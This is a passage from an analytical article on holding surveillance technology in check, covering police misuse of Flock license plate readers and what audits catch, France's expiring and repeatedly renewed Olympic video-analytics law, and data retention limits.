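In Illinois, an official outside the police examined the logs. In June 2025, after the Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion became public, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias's office announced that outside police had searched the system in the Chicago suburb of Mount Prospect for reasons to do with immigration. It counted 262 such searches from the middle of January through April 2025. The office said 46 out-of-state agencies had broken Illinois law with their searches, according to WJBC's *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says*. Giannoulias told Flock to cut off out-of-state access and promised regular audits.

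In August his office reported on a sample of 12 local agencies. According to *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025), it concluded that Flock lacked proper safeguards for sharing data and had been running a pilot with Customs and Border Protection that Flock's leadership did not know about.

A random sample of 12 agencies is enough to find a fault that affects many of them. If the border agency had reached half of the state's police departments, the chance of the sample missing all of those would be 0.5¹², or about one in 4,000. If it had reached one in ten, the chance would be 0.9¹², or 28%. Finding one dishonest officer's searches among thousands of honest ones is much harder.

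The audit led Flock to pause its federal pilots nationwide and suburbs to begin ending their contracts, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. By then, the border agency had been searching for months. Langley wrote that Flock reconstructed what had happened from the same audit logs its customers can use, so the company and the police had access to the evidence all along.

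### Officers who tracked people they knew

By August 2026 authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers of misusing plate readers, according to the Post's investigation. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers were following wives, girlfriends, former partners, those people's new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50.

The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, searched for the license plates of a former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. He admitted in a text message to one search. Bakely found the others months later on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects logs released by police agencies. A judge refused her a restraining order because there was not enough evidence that the stalking was continuing. State investigators arrested the chief in November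 2025 on charges including stalking, and he died before trial.

A Texas grand jury indicted a Lufkin officer on 100 felony counts after he allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Prosecutors in Greenfield, Indiana, accuse a deputy of running more than 6,000 searches.

The Institute for Justice found that police had discovered only a few of the cases on its list through their own investigations. Victims reported most of them, and journalists found others, including three in 2026 that they uncovered by noticing odd patterns in released logs. In Milwaukee, two people an officer was tracking looked themselves up on Have I Been Flocked, and the police department then took away most officers' access to the Flock database. Prosecutors there have also charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock, alleging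 that he had surveilled someone himself.

Langley argues that cases like these show that the logs work, because the logs gave investigators the evidence. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the 40-odd Flock cases "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country. That count includes only the cases somebody noticed. Marlow points out that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can say whether Flock and its tools catch 95% of them or 5%.

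### What a spot check finds

Suppose an officer makes seven improper searches and a supervisor reviews a random 1% of the log. The chance that the supervisor sees at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. Reviewing 10% raises it to 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The chance of detecting the misuse would be lower in practice, because the supervisor also has to recognize the search as improper. If only one improper entry in five looks wrong, the chances fall to about 1% and 13%.

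The same calculation for larger numbers of searches gives a rough idea of why the known cases lasted so long:

| Improper searches | 1% reviewed | 10% reviewed | 1% reviewed, one in five recognized | 10% reviewed, one in five recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 52% | 1% | 13% |
| 62 | 46% | over 99% | 12% | 71% |
| 600 | over 99% | over 99% | 70% | over 99% |

The middle row matches a lieutenant in Colleton County, South Carolina, whose employer fired him after finding that he had made 62 unauthorized searches in six months, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Second Colleton County officer fired for alleged flock camera misuse* (2026). The last row matches the Braselton chief. Even a careless check of 1% of entries would probably have found one of his searches, so it seems likely that nobody independent of him was checking.

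In August 2026 the police department in Milton, Georgia, fired a detective over seven searches for his wife's license plate in about two years, according to his lawyer, who says they took place during medical emergencies when a phone location app had failed. His wife has also said the searches related to her medical condition. DeFlock The USA's *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026) describes the released logs, in which an account with a label resembling his surname ran 1,329 searches without giving a medical or welfare reason for any of them. Nobody has confirmed that the account is his, and the logs cover only part of the period. If the detective's explanation is true, he could have protected himself by typing "medical emergency" at the time.

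Targeted checks work better than random ones because improper searches tend to follow patterns. A program can count how often each officer looks up each plate, and a rule that flags any plate an officer has searched five times without a case number would catch all seven searches together. The program can also look for searches made at odd hours or while the officer was off duty. Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* discusses an officer who searched for one plate 411 times. It says that 400 searches marked "sus" are not hard evidence of anything but do call for an investigation. A department could also compare its log with the plates registered to its officers' households, which would flag the first search, but this would not help a stranger whom an officer had noticed in the street.

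Flock will not publish the criteria its software uses. Secret rules are harder to evade, but outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

### Bluffton's audit and its limits

Bluffton, South Carolina, has about fifty license plate readers and oversees their use more closely than most towns do. Civilians audit the police department's searches every quarter, and the town has promised a public portal. In September 2026 the department added software that automatically reviews searches and alerts supervisors to possible misuse, according to *S.C. Police Use AI to Detect Misuse of Flock Camera Searches* (2026).

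These controls all cover Bluffton's own accounts. The town's civilian auditors could probably identify the outside agencies that search its cameras, although DeFlock The USA argues that they cannot. The North Carolina log it cites as a comparison lists outside agencies and counts their searches, and Bluffton could presumably obtain the same kind of log and give it to its auditors. They would then know, for example, that a police department in Texas had searched for a plate and given "investigation" as its reason.

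Bluffton's auditors still could not check whether the stated reason was true, because the town has no authority over the Texas department. They could make the best use of an outside log by counting searches by agency and stated offense, then cutting off the agencies that look worst. In the North Carolina log, the Houston police accounted for 327,222 searches.

### Case numbers, flags and portals

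Until July 2025, Flock's customers could not require their officers to enter a case number. Once the requirement becomes universal at the end of 2026, an emergency search without a number will trigger a review by the agency's administrator. Sarasota Magazine (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone will check the numbers against real cases. Marlow sees little reason to expect the measure to work better once it is compulsory, because officers have evaded it so easily.

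This seems too pessimistic if supervisors do look up the numbers. The sheriff's office in Oconee County, South Carolina, says its captains already review their officers' searches every month (Wood, 2026, *South Carolina County Escalates Fight Over Flock Cameras*).

The second change is Audit Assistance, a tool Flock launched in April 2026. It scans searches for suspicious patterns, such as the same plate appearing under several case numbers (Techlicious, 2026). An officer inventing case numbers might well leave that pattern. About a third of Flock's customers had turned the tool on by August, and the rest must do so by the end of the year. In Bibb County, Georgia, the sheriff credited it with exposing three former deputies. Flock says it also flagged signs of misconduct in Albany, Georgia, where the police department fired five officers, who were later arrested. *Tool for tracking Flock camera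 access leads to more police abuse allegations* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) describes further investigations in the state.

The flags go to the agency's administrator, who in some towns is the police chief. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reports that towns have fired chiefs, and prosecutors have charged some, over misuse of Flock. Langley hopes that mayors and city managers will press for outside supervision. Flock also plans to lock out officers automatically when their searches look abnormal, until an administrator reviews the searches. This is the most promising change because it would stop the next search before anyone reads the log. But it still depends on the administrator, even when the suspicious searches come from the administrator's own account.

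More than 1,500 agencies have published a Flock portal showing their policy, sharing partners and search activity, according to Langley. That is roughly a fifth of Flock's police customers. Residents can use a portal to see how much their police search, but a full log allowed reporters to notice one officer looking for one car.

Police have real reasons to withhold full logs. In August 2026, Oconee County's council voted unanimously to ask for the sheriff's unredacted log after Sheriff Mike Crenshaw acknowledged disciplining an employee for misuse. Crenshaw replied that entries can contain a plate, a suspected crime and a case number, which could expose juveniles and victims of sexual assault. He asked the state attorney general whether he could legally release them, and suggested that council members might read the log at his office without copying it, which seems a reasonable compromise.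 He then canceled the Flock contract for five cameras, at about $3,000 each per year, saying he wanted to save money. *South Carolina County Demands Preservation Of Flock Audit Logs* (Wood, 2026) reports that the council questioned the timing and demanded that the logs be preserved.

National data sharing has made logs harder to hide because other agencies hold copies of the entries. Bob Sklar found on Have I Been Flocked that Indiana police had searched his plate 63 times between December 2024 and the end of 2025. WDRB reported that journalists confirmed dozens of the searches with logs from departments in other states. If the copies sent to other agencies no longer included plate numbers, people like Sklar could no longer find searches of their plates this way.

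### Whether logging has reduced misuse

No published study appears to show that logging or log review has reduced misuse of a city surveillance system. In the known cases, logs have exposed misuse, helped to convict officers and sometimes led a department to restrict access. Nobody has independently evaluated Audit Assistance. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project advises against using it to replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

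The cases raise doubts about whether audit logs deter misuse. Langley told the Post that officers should know they "will be held accountable", yet many of those accused had run hundreds or thousands of searches under their own names. They probably did not expect anyone to check the logs. But a list of offenders leaves out anyone the logs deterred.

Trends in case numbers are no better as evidence. The Institute for Justice lists 27 cases of officers tracking people for personal reasons in August and September 2026, compared with four in the same months of 2025. But some of the conduct in the newer cases went back years, and the rise followed the launch of Audit Assistance and the Post's investigation, so better detection must explain much of the increase.

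The remaining two-thirds of Flock's police customers have to turn on Audit Assistance by the end of 2026. Researchers could test the tool's effect by using released logs to compare how often officers repeatedly searched for one plate without a case number before and after the change. Studying only the departments that adopted the tool voluntarily would be a weaker test, since they were probably more careful to begin with.

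## Expiry dates for pilots and emergency powers

A sunset term takes effect without anyone having to act, whereas an audit log is useful only if somebody reads it. Ordinarily, opponents of a surveillance program must win a repeal vote at every stage, from the committee to the full chamber. A sunset term shifts that burden to the program's supporters. If they cannot agree on a text, run out of time or make a procedural mistake, the power lapses.

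An expiry date works as intended only if legislators learn how the program performed before they vote, and treat weak results as a reason to let it end. They may instead renew it out of habit, or extend it before the evaluators report. The equipment may also stay in place after the legal power expires, so that the police need only a new law to switch it back on.

### France's Olympic experiment

French cities including Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes bought software to analyze camera footage before any statute covered its real-time use. In July 2022 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, said that only a specific law could make police use of such software legitimate, and that the decision to allow it should not result from a series of local initiatives. Parliament passed such a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Article 10 of the law of May 19, 2023 let police, fire services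 and transport security staff run algorithms on live camera footage as an experiment until March 31, 2025.

The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), lists eight events that the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in a forbidden area
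- a person on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

The law banned facial recognition, any other biometric identification and any link to other databases of personal data. An alert could draw an operator's attention but could not by itself justify a decision about a person. Because the law allowed only real-time analysis, police could not use the software afterward to look for a suspect. The software could flag an abandoned bag but not search for its owner.

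Each use also had to be authorized by a prefect, the central government's local representative, for a particular sports, recreational or cultural event and for a month at most. When deputies challenged the law, France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the experiment, partly because of these time limits. It added that a prefect must end an authorization as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold.

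These rules stopped at least one project. The national railway, SNCF, and the Paris transit operator, RATP, had joined a European program called Prevent, which developed software to find the owner of an abandoned bag by features such as clothing color. They canceled the operational tests planned for 2024 because the new law did not provide for such searches and allowed only products chosen in a national tender. The operators wanted the tests and prototypes existed, and the committee recorded why the tests did not happen. Documented blocks like this are rare, and this one resulted from the limits on what the software could do, not from the expiry date.

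### What the evaluators found

The law required the government to give parliament an evaluation three months before the experiment ended. An independent chairman, Christian Vigouroux, led a committee that included two deputies, two senators, outside experts, and representatives of the police and transport operators. The interior ministry formally appointed its members in June 2024, about five weeks before the Games. They were still visiting control rooms on January 6, 2025, after the report was due, and could not cover the last tests.

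Their figures show how little the alerts led to:

| User and event | Alerts | False alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | 431 | 10% | 55 prompted action by the command room |
| RATP, Olympics | 2,085 | 25% | 14 passed to the control room |
| SNCF, Olympics | 989 | under 20% | 3 interventions on the ground |
| Cannes, 2024 film festival | 37,194 | not given | no intervention on the ground |

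The rows are not strictly comparable, because each operator tuned the software and counted differently. The Paris police kept no statistics for the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet familiar enough with the tool. Over the whole evaluation, the committee found only one police intervention in Paris and its suburbs that would not have happened without the software. It took place on an uninhabited island with no permanent patrols, near the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne.

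The software worked best at spotting people in forbidden areas, such as railway tracks. It was much worse with abandoned objects. SNCF received 270 such alerts during the Olympics, of which 168 were wrong, another 81 were for cleaning equipment, and 21 were relevant. The software sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects. In tests for fires it reacted to car headlights and illuminated signs, and in Cannes it once mistook the sidewalk for a person who had fallen. Cannes sent officers to check one weapon alert, at a Christmas market, and they found an unsharpened katana won at a fairground stall.

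Counting interventions understates the software's usefulness somewhat, because an operator who checks an alert and rules out a danger has also done something useful. RATP halved its response time to alerts. The results in Cannes improved between the film festival and the Christmas market, after technicians chose better cameras and adjusted the settings. The staff who used the system mostly liked it.

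The committee also pointed out that the software was less useful at the Olympics than at ordinary events, because there were police and volunteers everywhere, although Parliament had justified the experiment by the exceptional risks of the Games. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, reports that parliamentarians agreed with the committee that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games.

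The committee found no breach of fundamental rights, but it warned that the system could be used beyond its legal purposes and that people could get used to such surveillance. It left politicians to decide whether to end the system, extend it or make it permanent, because it considered the experiment too narrow to settle the general value of AI in video surveillance.

### A lapse by accident

The committee notes that some members of parliament proposed general use of such software before the experiment had started, let alone been evaluated. It cites a bill on biometric recognition in public places that the Senate passed in June 2023, less than four weeks after the Olympics law.

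The extension was an amendment to a bill on transport security. Deputies held the final vote on the bill on March 18, 2025, thirteen days before the experiment was due to end, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports* (2025). On April 24 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on procedural grounds. An amendment must have at least an indirect link to the original bill, and the Council found none, according to a submission that the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) made in a later case. The president signed the rest of the bill four days later, as the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025* (2025) records.

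By then the experiment had ended on its original deadline. The committee had concluded that real-time analysis for preventive policing was possible only under the experiment, so from April 1, 2025 the police and transport operators had no legal basis for such analysis. Deputies were still debating a renewal on December 17, so the lapse lasted at least eight and a half months.

Because the 2023 law had an expiry date, a drafting mistake ended the power even though its supporters had a majority in parliament. If the law had been permanent, the power would have continued despite the Council's ruling against the amendment. The evaluation's modest results did not cause the lapse, since the legislators who voted had wanted to keep the power.

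The lapse also did not affect anyone who had never relied on the law. The Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) records an opponent of the renewal saying that some cities already had such software, in breach of the law. The evaluation had reported similar signs a year earlier. The department of Loire-Atlantique, for example, fitted the Saint-Nazaire bridge with a system in June 2023 and went to court when the prefecture objected.

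### Renewed to 2027, then to 2030

Supporters of the software wanted to continue the experiment despite the evaluation. In a 2025 inquiry, the law committee of the Sénat, the upper house, judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and leaned toward an extension. The committee cited the users' unanimous approval and the evaluators' finding that the experiment did not violate civil liberties.

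A sunset term is supposed to put the burden of proof on those who want to renew, but the senators treated a lack of proof as a reason to continue. They had good reason to want more time to find out whether the software works, because almost all the testing outside Cannes involved software from one company, Wintics, with only about four months of trial runs before the Games. On their reasoning, though, an experiment with strict limits can always earn an extension, because the limits explain why the results are thin.

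The second attempt at renewal was in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which kept the software legal until December 31, 2027, more than two years before those Games. A deputy who had held hearings on the bill justified the early start to the Assemblée nationale's law committee by saying that the 2024 organizers had run short of time to get the software ready. Opponents tried to make the end date a year earlier in *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), but the committee rejected it, and the renewal became law.

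The extension had hardly begun when the government asked for another, in a broad 2026 public order bill known as RIPOST. Legislators removed the article, but the government restored it in July through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), which moved the end date to December 31, 2030. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues from the Green group proposed keeping the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software was effective. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council approved most of the law on August 14, and La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the extension to 2030 is in force.

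The 2030 Olympics bill set a deadline of September 30, 2027 for the next evaluation. The government got its extension more than a year before that date, through an amendment that also moved the evaluation to 2030. It is unclear whether the old committee, which had been skeptical of the software's usefulness, will carry it out.

RIPOST also widened the experiment. The 2023 law covered sports, recreational and cultural events. The new law adds other events, and the government gave an international summit as an example. It also adds buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, such as a tourist site. The interior minister decides which places qualify. The government's text would have let the software run at permanently exposed places for as long as their cameras had a permit. According to La Quadrature du Net, the limit in the final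 law is three months, renewable for as long as the threat lasts. The group fears that this will amount to near-permanent use.

The government said that the wider scope would let it test the software in more varied settings and that the purposes remained strictly the same. The purposes did stay the same, and the amendment kept the ban on facial recognition. But the software has moved from occasional events toward fixed places, and the closed list of services that could act on its alerts became "competent security services". These changes are a safeguard rollback in Naarttijärvi's sense.

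La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the software, calls this a strategy of small steps. It argues that the authorities already read the risk of terrorism or serious violence very broadly, since they used the software at Taylor Swift concerts. The concerts are not strong evidence of this, because a packed arena is a plausible target and the law allowed operators to test the software only at such events. The group's criticism of the end dates is stronger, because there have been three in a little over three years, each later than the last, which makes it hard to regard any of them as final.

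One attempted expansion failed when a joint parliamentary committee dropped deputy Paul Midy's proposal to legalize software that scans supermarkets for suspicious gestures. La Quadrature du Net says that shops use such software widely even though the CNIL and France's highest administrative court consider it unlawful.

### Moscow's five-year experiment

In Moscow, an expiry date covered the AI experiment but not the police's use of the cameras. The 2020 federal law behind the experiment took effect that July for five years and let participating companies process anonymized personal data to develop AI. A 2024 amendment dealt with more sensitive data. Olifirenko (2025) describes the law's special rules for facial images and voice recordings, which organizations may transfer without the consent of the people concerned.

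Anonymizing a face is harder than anonymizing a travel record, because deleting the name from a photograph does little if somebody else has a labeled picture of the same person and software to compare the two. The amendment also came when the experiment had about a year left. Adding faces and voices that late suggests, but does not prove, that legislators expected the work to continue in some form.

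The experiment's five-year term ended in mid-2025, but this could not stop the police from using facial recognition, because they relied on ordinary laws with no end date. Detentions after camera alerts were still being reported that October.

Anyone writing an expiry date into the rules for a city system would have to find every law that permits the use. If police can demand the same data under a general power, the special power can expire with no noticeable effect. The rules could prevent this as Germany's truck toll law does, by barring any use of the data under other laws.

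### Emergencies without an end date

Emergency powers pose a different problem because nobody knows when an emergency will end. Lawmakers can set a short term and renew it, or have the power end when a condition is met. Australia took the second approach with its COVIDSafe app, requiring the health department to delete the data once the app was no longer needed.

An expiry date ends an emergency power automatically, whereas a condition requires an official to declare that the danger has passed. That official is often the one who requested or granted the power. The Constitutional Council's 2023 ruling obliges French prefects to end an authorization as soon as its conditions are no longer met, and RIPOST has a similar rule. Under both, the prefect who saw a serious risk must also recognize that it has gone. A court can step in, but the original authorizations lasted a month at most, and a lawsuit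 can easily take longer.

The COVIDSafe condition probably worked because keeping the app had few benefits. By 2022 the app was of little use, and the law prevented anyone else from using its data. When a camera system also helps police with other work, someone can always point to a remaining danger as a reason to keep it.

### Pilots that ended

Surveillance trials sometimes end on schedule. The Comité d'évaluation mentions an AI video trial in the London Underground that ran from October 2022 to September 2023. The Prevent trial, 90% funded by the European Commission, ended in August 2024 after its planned 36 months. Both were technical tests. Prevent had a fixed period and budget, so continuing it would have required both a decision and new money. Neither trial is known to have ended because of a poor evaluation.

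Interest in these uses also continued after the tests ended. Similar trials were still under way on London's transport network in early 2025. In France, the evaluators listed Prevent's method, finding people by their appearance, among the options parliament might consider if it extended the Olympic experiment. They also raised the option of allowing the software for any purpose connected with people's safety, but warned that this would make it a routine police technique.

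The French evaluation clause worked better than many, as Parliament received a detailed and candid report, though slightly late. By contrast, the 2025 transport security law called for four reports and a 2024 law on foreign interference called for three, but none had arrived by February 2026, according to a tally by the law committee of the Assemblée nationale (2026). Some of these may not have been due yet.

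But the clause only required the government to deliver a report, so parliament could vote for an extension before receiving it. A stricter version could bar any extension until the evaluators have reported, and require operators to uninstall the software on the final day, so that a renewal would mean installing it again. A majority that wants an extension could repeal such a clause, but it would have to vote openly to proceed without the evaluation.

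## Deleting data early or never collecting it

A sunset term ends a surveillance power, but the data officials collected under it can remain. A retention period sets a deadline for deleting the data. Once an agency has deleted a record, nobody can search it, even if the law or the people in office change.

A rule about who may use data has to hold every time somebody wants it, for as long as the data exists, while deletion has to work only once for each record. Hungary's parliament could open the national face register for petty offenses in one day because the register already held the photos. If a city keeps plate records for only 21 days, a new government, a careless vendor or a hacker will have at most the past 21 days of records to misuse or expose.

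Storing data also exposes a city to requests it did not plan for. On February 24, 2026, a judge in Washington State ruled that footage from Everett's license plate readers was a public record, which anyone could request. The mayor paused the cameras the next day, according to The Daily Herald's *Automated license plate reader bill heads to governor's desk* (2026). The state legislature soon exempted plate data from the public records law, but a city that had kept no footage would not have needed the exemption.

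### Retention rules for license plate readers

New Hampshire has the strictest rule of the states compared here. The state statute *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* forbids police to record or transmit the plates they read and requires them to delete each one beyond recovery within three minutes. Police can keep a plate's data only if a watchlist match led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast, and then only until the court case ends. The ACLU of Indiana recommends the law as a model, arguing that police can check a plate against a watchlist in seconds and so do not need records of everyone's trips.

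Virginia's 2025 law lets police keep license plate reader data for 21 days, or longer if it is part of an ongoing investigation, prosecution or civil action (Code of Virginia, *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*). Governor Glenn Youngkin had asked legislators to allow 30 days, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine. The law does not apply to cameras that enforce tolls, parking rules or speed limits, so it would not have covered a system like London's charging cameras.

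Several states followed in 2026 with limits on how long license plate reader data can be kept. The Washington State Legislature's *Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026) set a 21-day limit for police from March 30, and 30 days for traffic studies. Oregon's governor signed a law on March 31 that took effect immediately (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*) and set a 30-day limit (Hoodline, 2026, *Oregon slaps new limits on plate spies*). Kentucky adopted a 90-day limit in April (BillTrack50, 2026). Connecticut's 21-day limit took effect on October 1 (Chen, 2026, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*).

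Where no law sets a limit, police departments choose their own. In 2020, Los Angeles kept images for at least five years, Sacramento and Marin County for two years, and Fresno for one, Courthouse News reported. Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) reports that Flock now recommends keeping data for seven days instead of 30 but lets existing customers keep their old settings, and that the American Civil Liberties Union wants a 48-hour limit.

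Washington also bars agencies from collecting license plate data at clinics that provide protected health care, immigration facilities, schools, places of worship, courts and food banks. But the law defines these places as the building and its adjacent parking lots, so a plate reader on the main road a block away could still record most of the people driving there.

### A search twenty days later

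Suppose one camera reads 10,000 plates a day, and a detective learns 20 days after a crime that a particular car may have been involved. The retention rule decides what the detective can find:

| Rule | Reads stored at any time | Is the day of the crime still there? | Days before the crime still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (New Hampshire) | about 20 | no | none |
| 48 hours (ACLU proposal) | 20,000 | no | none |
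| 7 days (Flock's new recommendation) | 70,000 | no | none |
| 21 days (Virginia, Washington, Connecticut) | 210,000 | yes | 1 |
| 30 days (Oregon) | 300,000 | yes | 10 |
| 90 days (Kentucky) | 900,000 | yes | 70 |
| 5 years (Los Angeles in 2020) | 18 million | yes | nearly 5 years |

The second column is 10,000 reads a day multiplied by the number of days. For New Hampshire, that rate is about seven reads a minute, or 21 in three minutes. The last column is the retention period minus the 20 days that have passed.

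A detective can learn whether the car passed the camera that night under either a 21-day or a 30-day rule, but the 30-day rule reveals more about the driver's ordinary life. A commuter who passes twice a day appears 42 times in 21 days of records and 60 times in 30. One camera shows only the hours of the commute, but a town with fifty can often show where the car spends the night. According to the American Immigration Council and IRIS, the ACLU of Washington called its state's 21-day limit a compromise only marginally shorter than the usual 30 days. The table supports this and shows a larger change between 21 days and seven.

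New Hampshire's police could still keep a few records. CBS News reported that in Los Angeles, about 400,000 of 320 million stored images, or one in 800, had matched a list of wanted vehicles. At that rate, the camera in the example would produce 12 or 13 matches a day. Even if every match led to an arrest, police would have kept 250 of 200,000 reads after 20 days.

That row of the table makes the law sound broader than it is. The New Hampshire General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device* defines a reader as a device mounted on a vehicle and operated by an officer. A camera on a pole doesn't meet that definition, so any limits on it must come from other laws.

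A short retention period does little to stop police who act quickly. San Diego's police used streetlight video in hundreds of investigations, although the lights kept it for only five days. Western Australian police had an order for check-in data two days after the racetrack murder, and Moscow police woke Artem Pugachev four days after the rally he attended. But in Nikolay Glukhin's case, Moscow police requested metro footage ten days after his ride. If the metro had deleted its video after a week, it would have had no footage from that day.

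A seven-day limit therefore does little to stop detectives with a fresh case. It works better against people who think of a new use later, such as an officer curious about where a former partner went last month, or a new government that wants to know who attended last year's protests.

### The police case for keeping data longer

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have set a default 60-day limit on how long public agencies could keep license plate data. He argued that police may not realize until after 60 days that they need the data, particularly in cold cases (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). This is a real drawback of early deletion. Most retention laws let police preserve data for an open case, but that helps only if they already know which plates matter. If a witness names a suspect a year later, the record of where the suspect's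 car was on the night of the crime will be gone.

The California Highway Patrol already had a 60-day limit, which suggests that a large police force can operate with a limit of this length. This does not fully answer Newsom's argument, because the patrol can keep data longer as evidence or for felonies under investigation (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

No published study appears to have measured how often old plate data solves a crime. The California State Auditor (2020) found that none of the four agencies it reviewed had considered how useful images remained over time when they set their retention periods. Although 99.9% of the Los Angeles images had matched no list, they could still help solve a crime, because a detective might later search them for a car that nobody was looking for when it passed.

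Vermont offers a little evidence that the benefits can be small. Its police collected millions of plate reads over 18 months in a central database, which officers could search only by asking its staff. Vermont Public's *Vermont cops are scanning more license plates than ever* (2016) credits the plate readers with finding a missing person in 2014 and two missing cars in 2013. By 2018 the state police and 17 other agencies had stopped using them. The state police blamed rules introduced in 2016 and the possible cost of replacing equipment, according to Seven Days' *Many Police Agencies in Vermont Stop Using License Plate Readers* (2018). Vermont is small and rural, and the benefits could be larger in a city.

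Agencies could easily report how old plate-reader data was when it proved useful, because their systems store the dates of each read and each search. Virginia and Washington now require annual reports on plate readers, covering matters such as searches, stops and sharing, but neither state requires this figure. Adding it would show within a few years whether a 21-day limit would cause agencies to lose many cases.

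The usual compromise is to preserve selected records. Connecticut lets police keep data past 21 days as evidence in an active criminal case if a supervisor approves. Police must also record the purpose and any case number. Flock's new Evidence Mode lets detectives preserve specific plate data for an active case. The ACLU warned that if an ordinary search is enough to preserve data, a lot of location information could be kept longer than seven days.

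### Equipment that collects less

Deletion depends on someone running the deletion software correctly. Engineers can avoid that problem by building equipment that never produces the sensitive data, or never lets it leave the device. For example, New Hampshire's law requires plate readers to be incapable of photographing the people in a car. A ban on looking at such pictures would have been weaker, because the pictures would still exist.

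A traffic camera can count vehicles on the device. Software finds the vehicles in each frame, adds them to a running total and discards the frame, so the city receives only a figure, such as 214 northbound cars between 8:00 and 8:15. San Diego's streetlights also counted vehicles on the device, but they stored the video.

A counting camera still captures images, so a software update could make it store frames, read plates or send video to the police. A court or legislature could also order a city to stop discarding the images. The city might not notice the change if the vendor controls the software, as Mountain View learned when Flock turned on nationwide searching. To prevent this, Washington's 2026 law bars vendors from changing a plate reader system, including through updates that alter sharing, "without the knowledge or explicit consent" of the agency. The word "or" may weaken the rule,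 since a vendor could argue that telling the agency is enough. A police department that wants the new function can also consent to it.

Sensors that cannot form an image are harder to repurpose. An inductive loop, a coil of wire under the road, detects a car by the change in the coil's magnetic field, and two loops in a row can also measure the car's speed. No software update can make a loop read a license plate, so a government that wanted plates would have to spend time and money installing cameras where people can see them. But loops also give the city much less information, since they cannot show where drivers come from or follow a car from one junction to the next.

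A sensor can be harmful even without a camera. In August 2026, at least three poles with Flock's listening devices stood near the state men's prison in Concord, New Hampshire, according to Matherly (2026) in *Monitor Investigates*. The state's plate reader law does not mention sound. A microphone installed to detect one kind of noise can often pick up others, and new software could allow it to recognize them.

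The contact-tracing system that Apple and Google released in 2020 is a third example of keeping data on the device. Each phone broadcast random numbers that changed every few minutes and stored the numbers it received from nearby phones. A user who tested positive could upload the keys to their own numbers. Every other phone then downloaded those keys and checked for matches. The health authority never received a list of who had met whom, so police could not demand one from it. In Singapore, by contrast, an infected person's record went to the health ministry, where police could obtain it under their general powers.

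Because of this protection, health officials could not telephone the contacts and had to rely on people to act on a warning from their phones. The protection also depended on software that Apple and Google could have updated to make phones report their matches. A government could have ordered them to try, or replaced the app with a centralized one, but it could have obtained only the encounters still stored on people's phones and those that came afterward.

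### What deletion leaves untouched

Deleting data early does not prevent live alerts, which need no stored record of who has passed. Moscow police caught one man in the metro two minutes after an alert, so New Hampshire's three-minute deletion rule would not have helped him. New Hampshire's law lets police scan for stolen cars and murder suspects, but also for suspended licenses, motor vehicle violations and "case-specific criminal investigative surveillance".

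Retention limits on plate reads also don't cover the watchlist. In August 2026, police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint after a Flock alert linked her car to a homicide. Milwaukee police later said an employee had failed to remove an outdated alert, Stateline reports. Deleting that alert would have helped her, but deleting records of her car's past movements would not have.

Another gap is that a camera owner's deletion does not remove copies, such as search results that officers have saved in case files. Connecticut's 21-day limit covers plate data however an agency acquired it, but the state has little control over agencies elsewhere. Police in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island can obtain Connecticut's data if they promise in writing to obey the act's prohibitions, including its bans on using the data for immigration enforcement and passing it on. Chen's summary of the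 promise does not mention deletion.

Data made from a record can also outlast it, as with San Diego's coded vehicle data and Hungary's face templates. To cover such data, a city would need Connecticut's wording, which defines plate data to include anything derived from the system.

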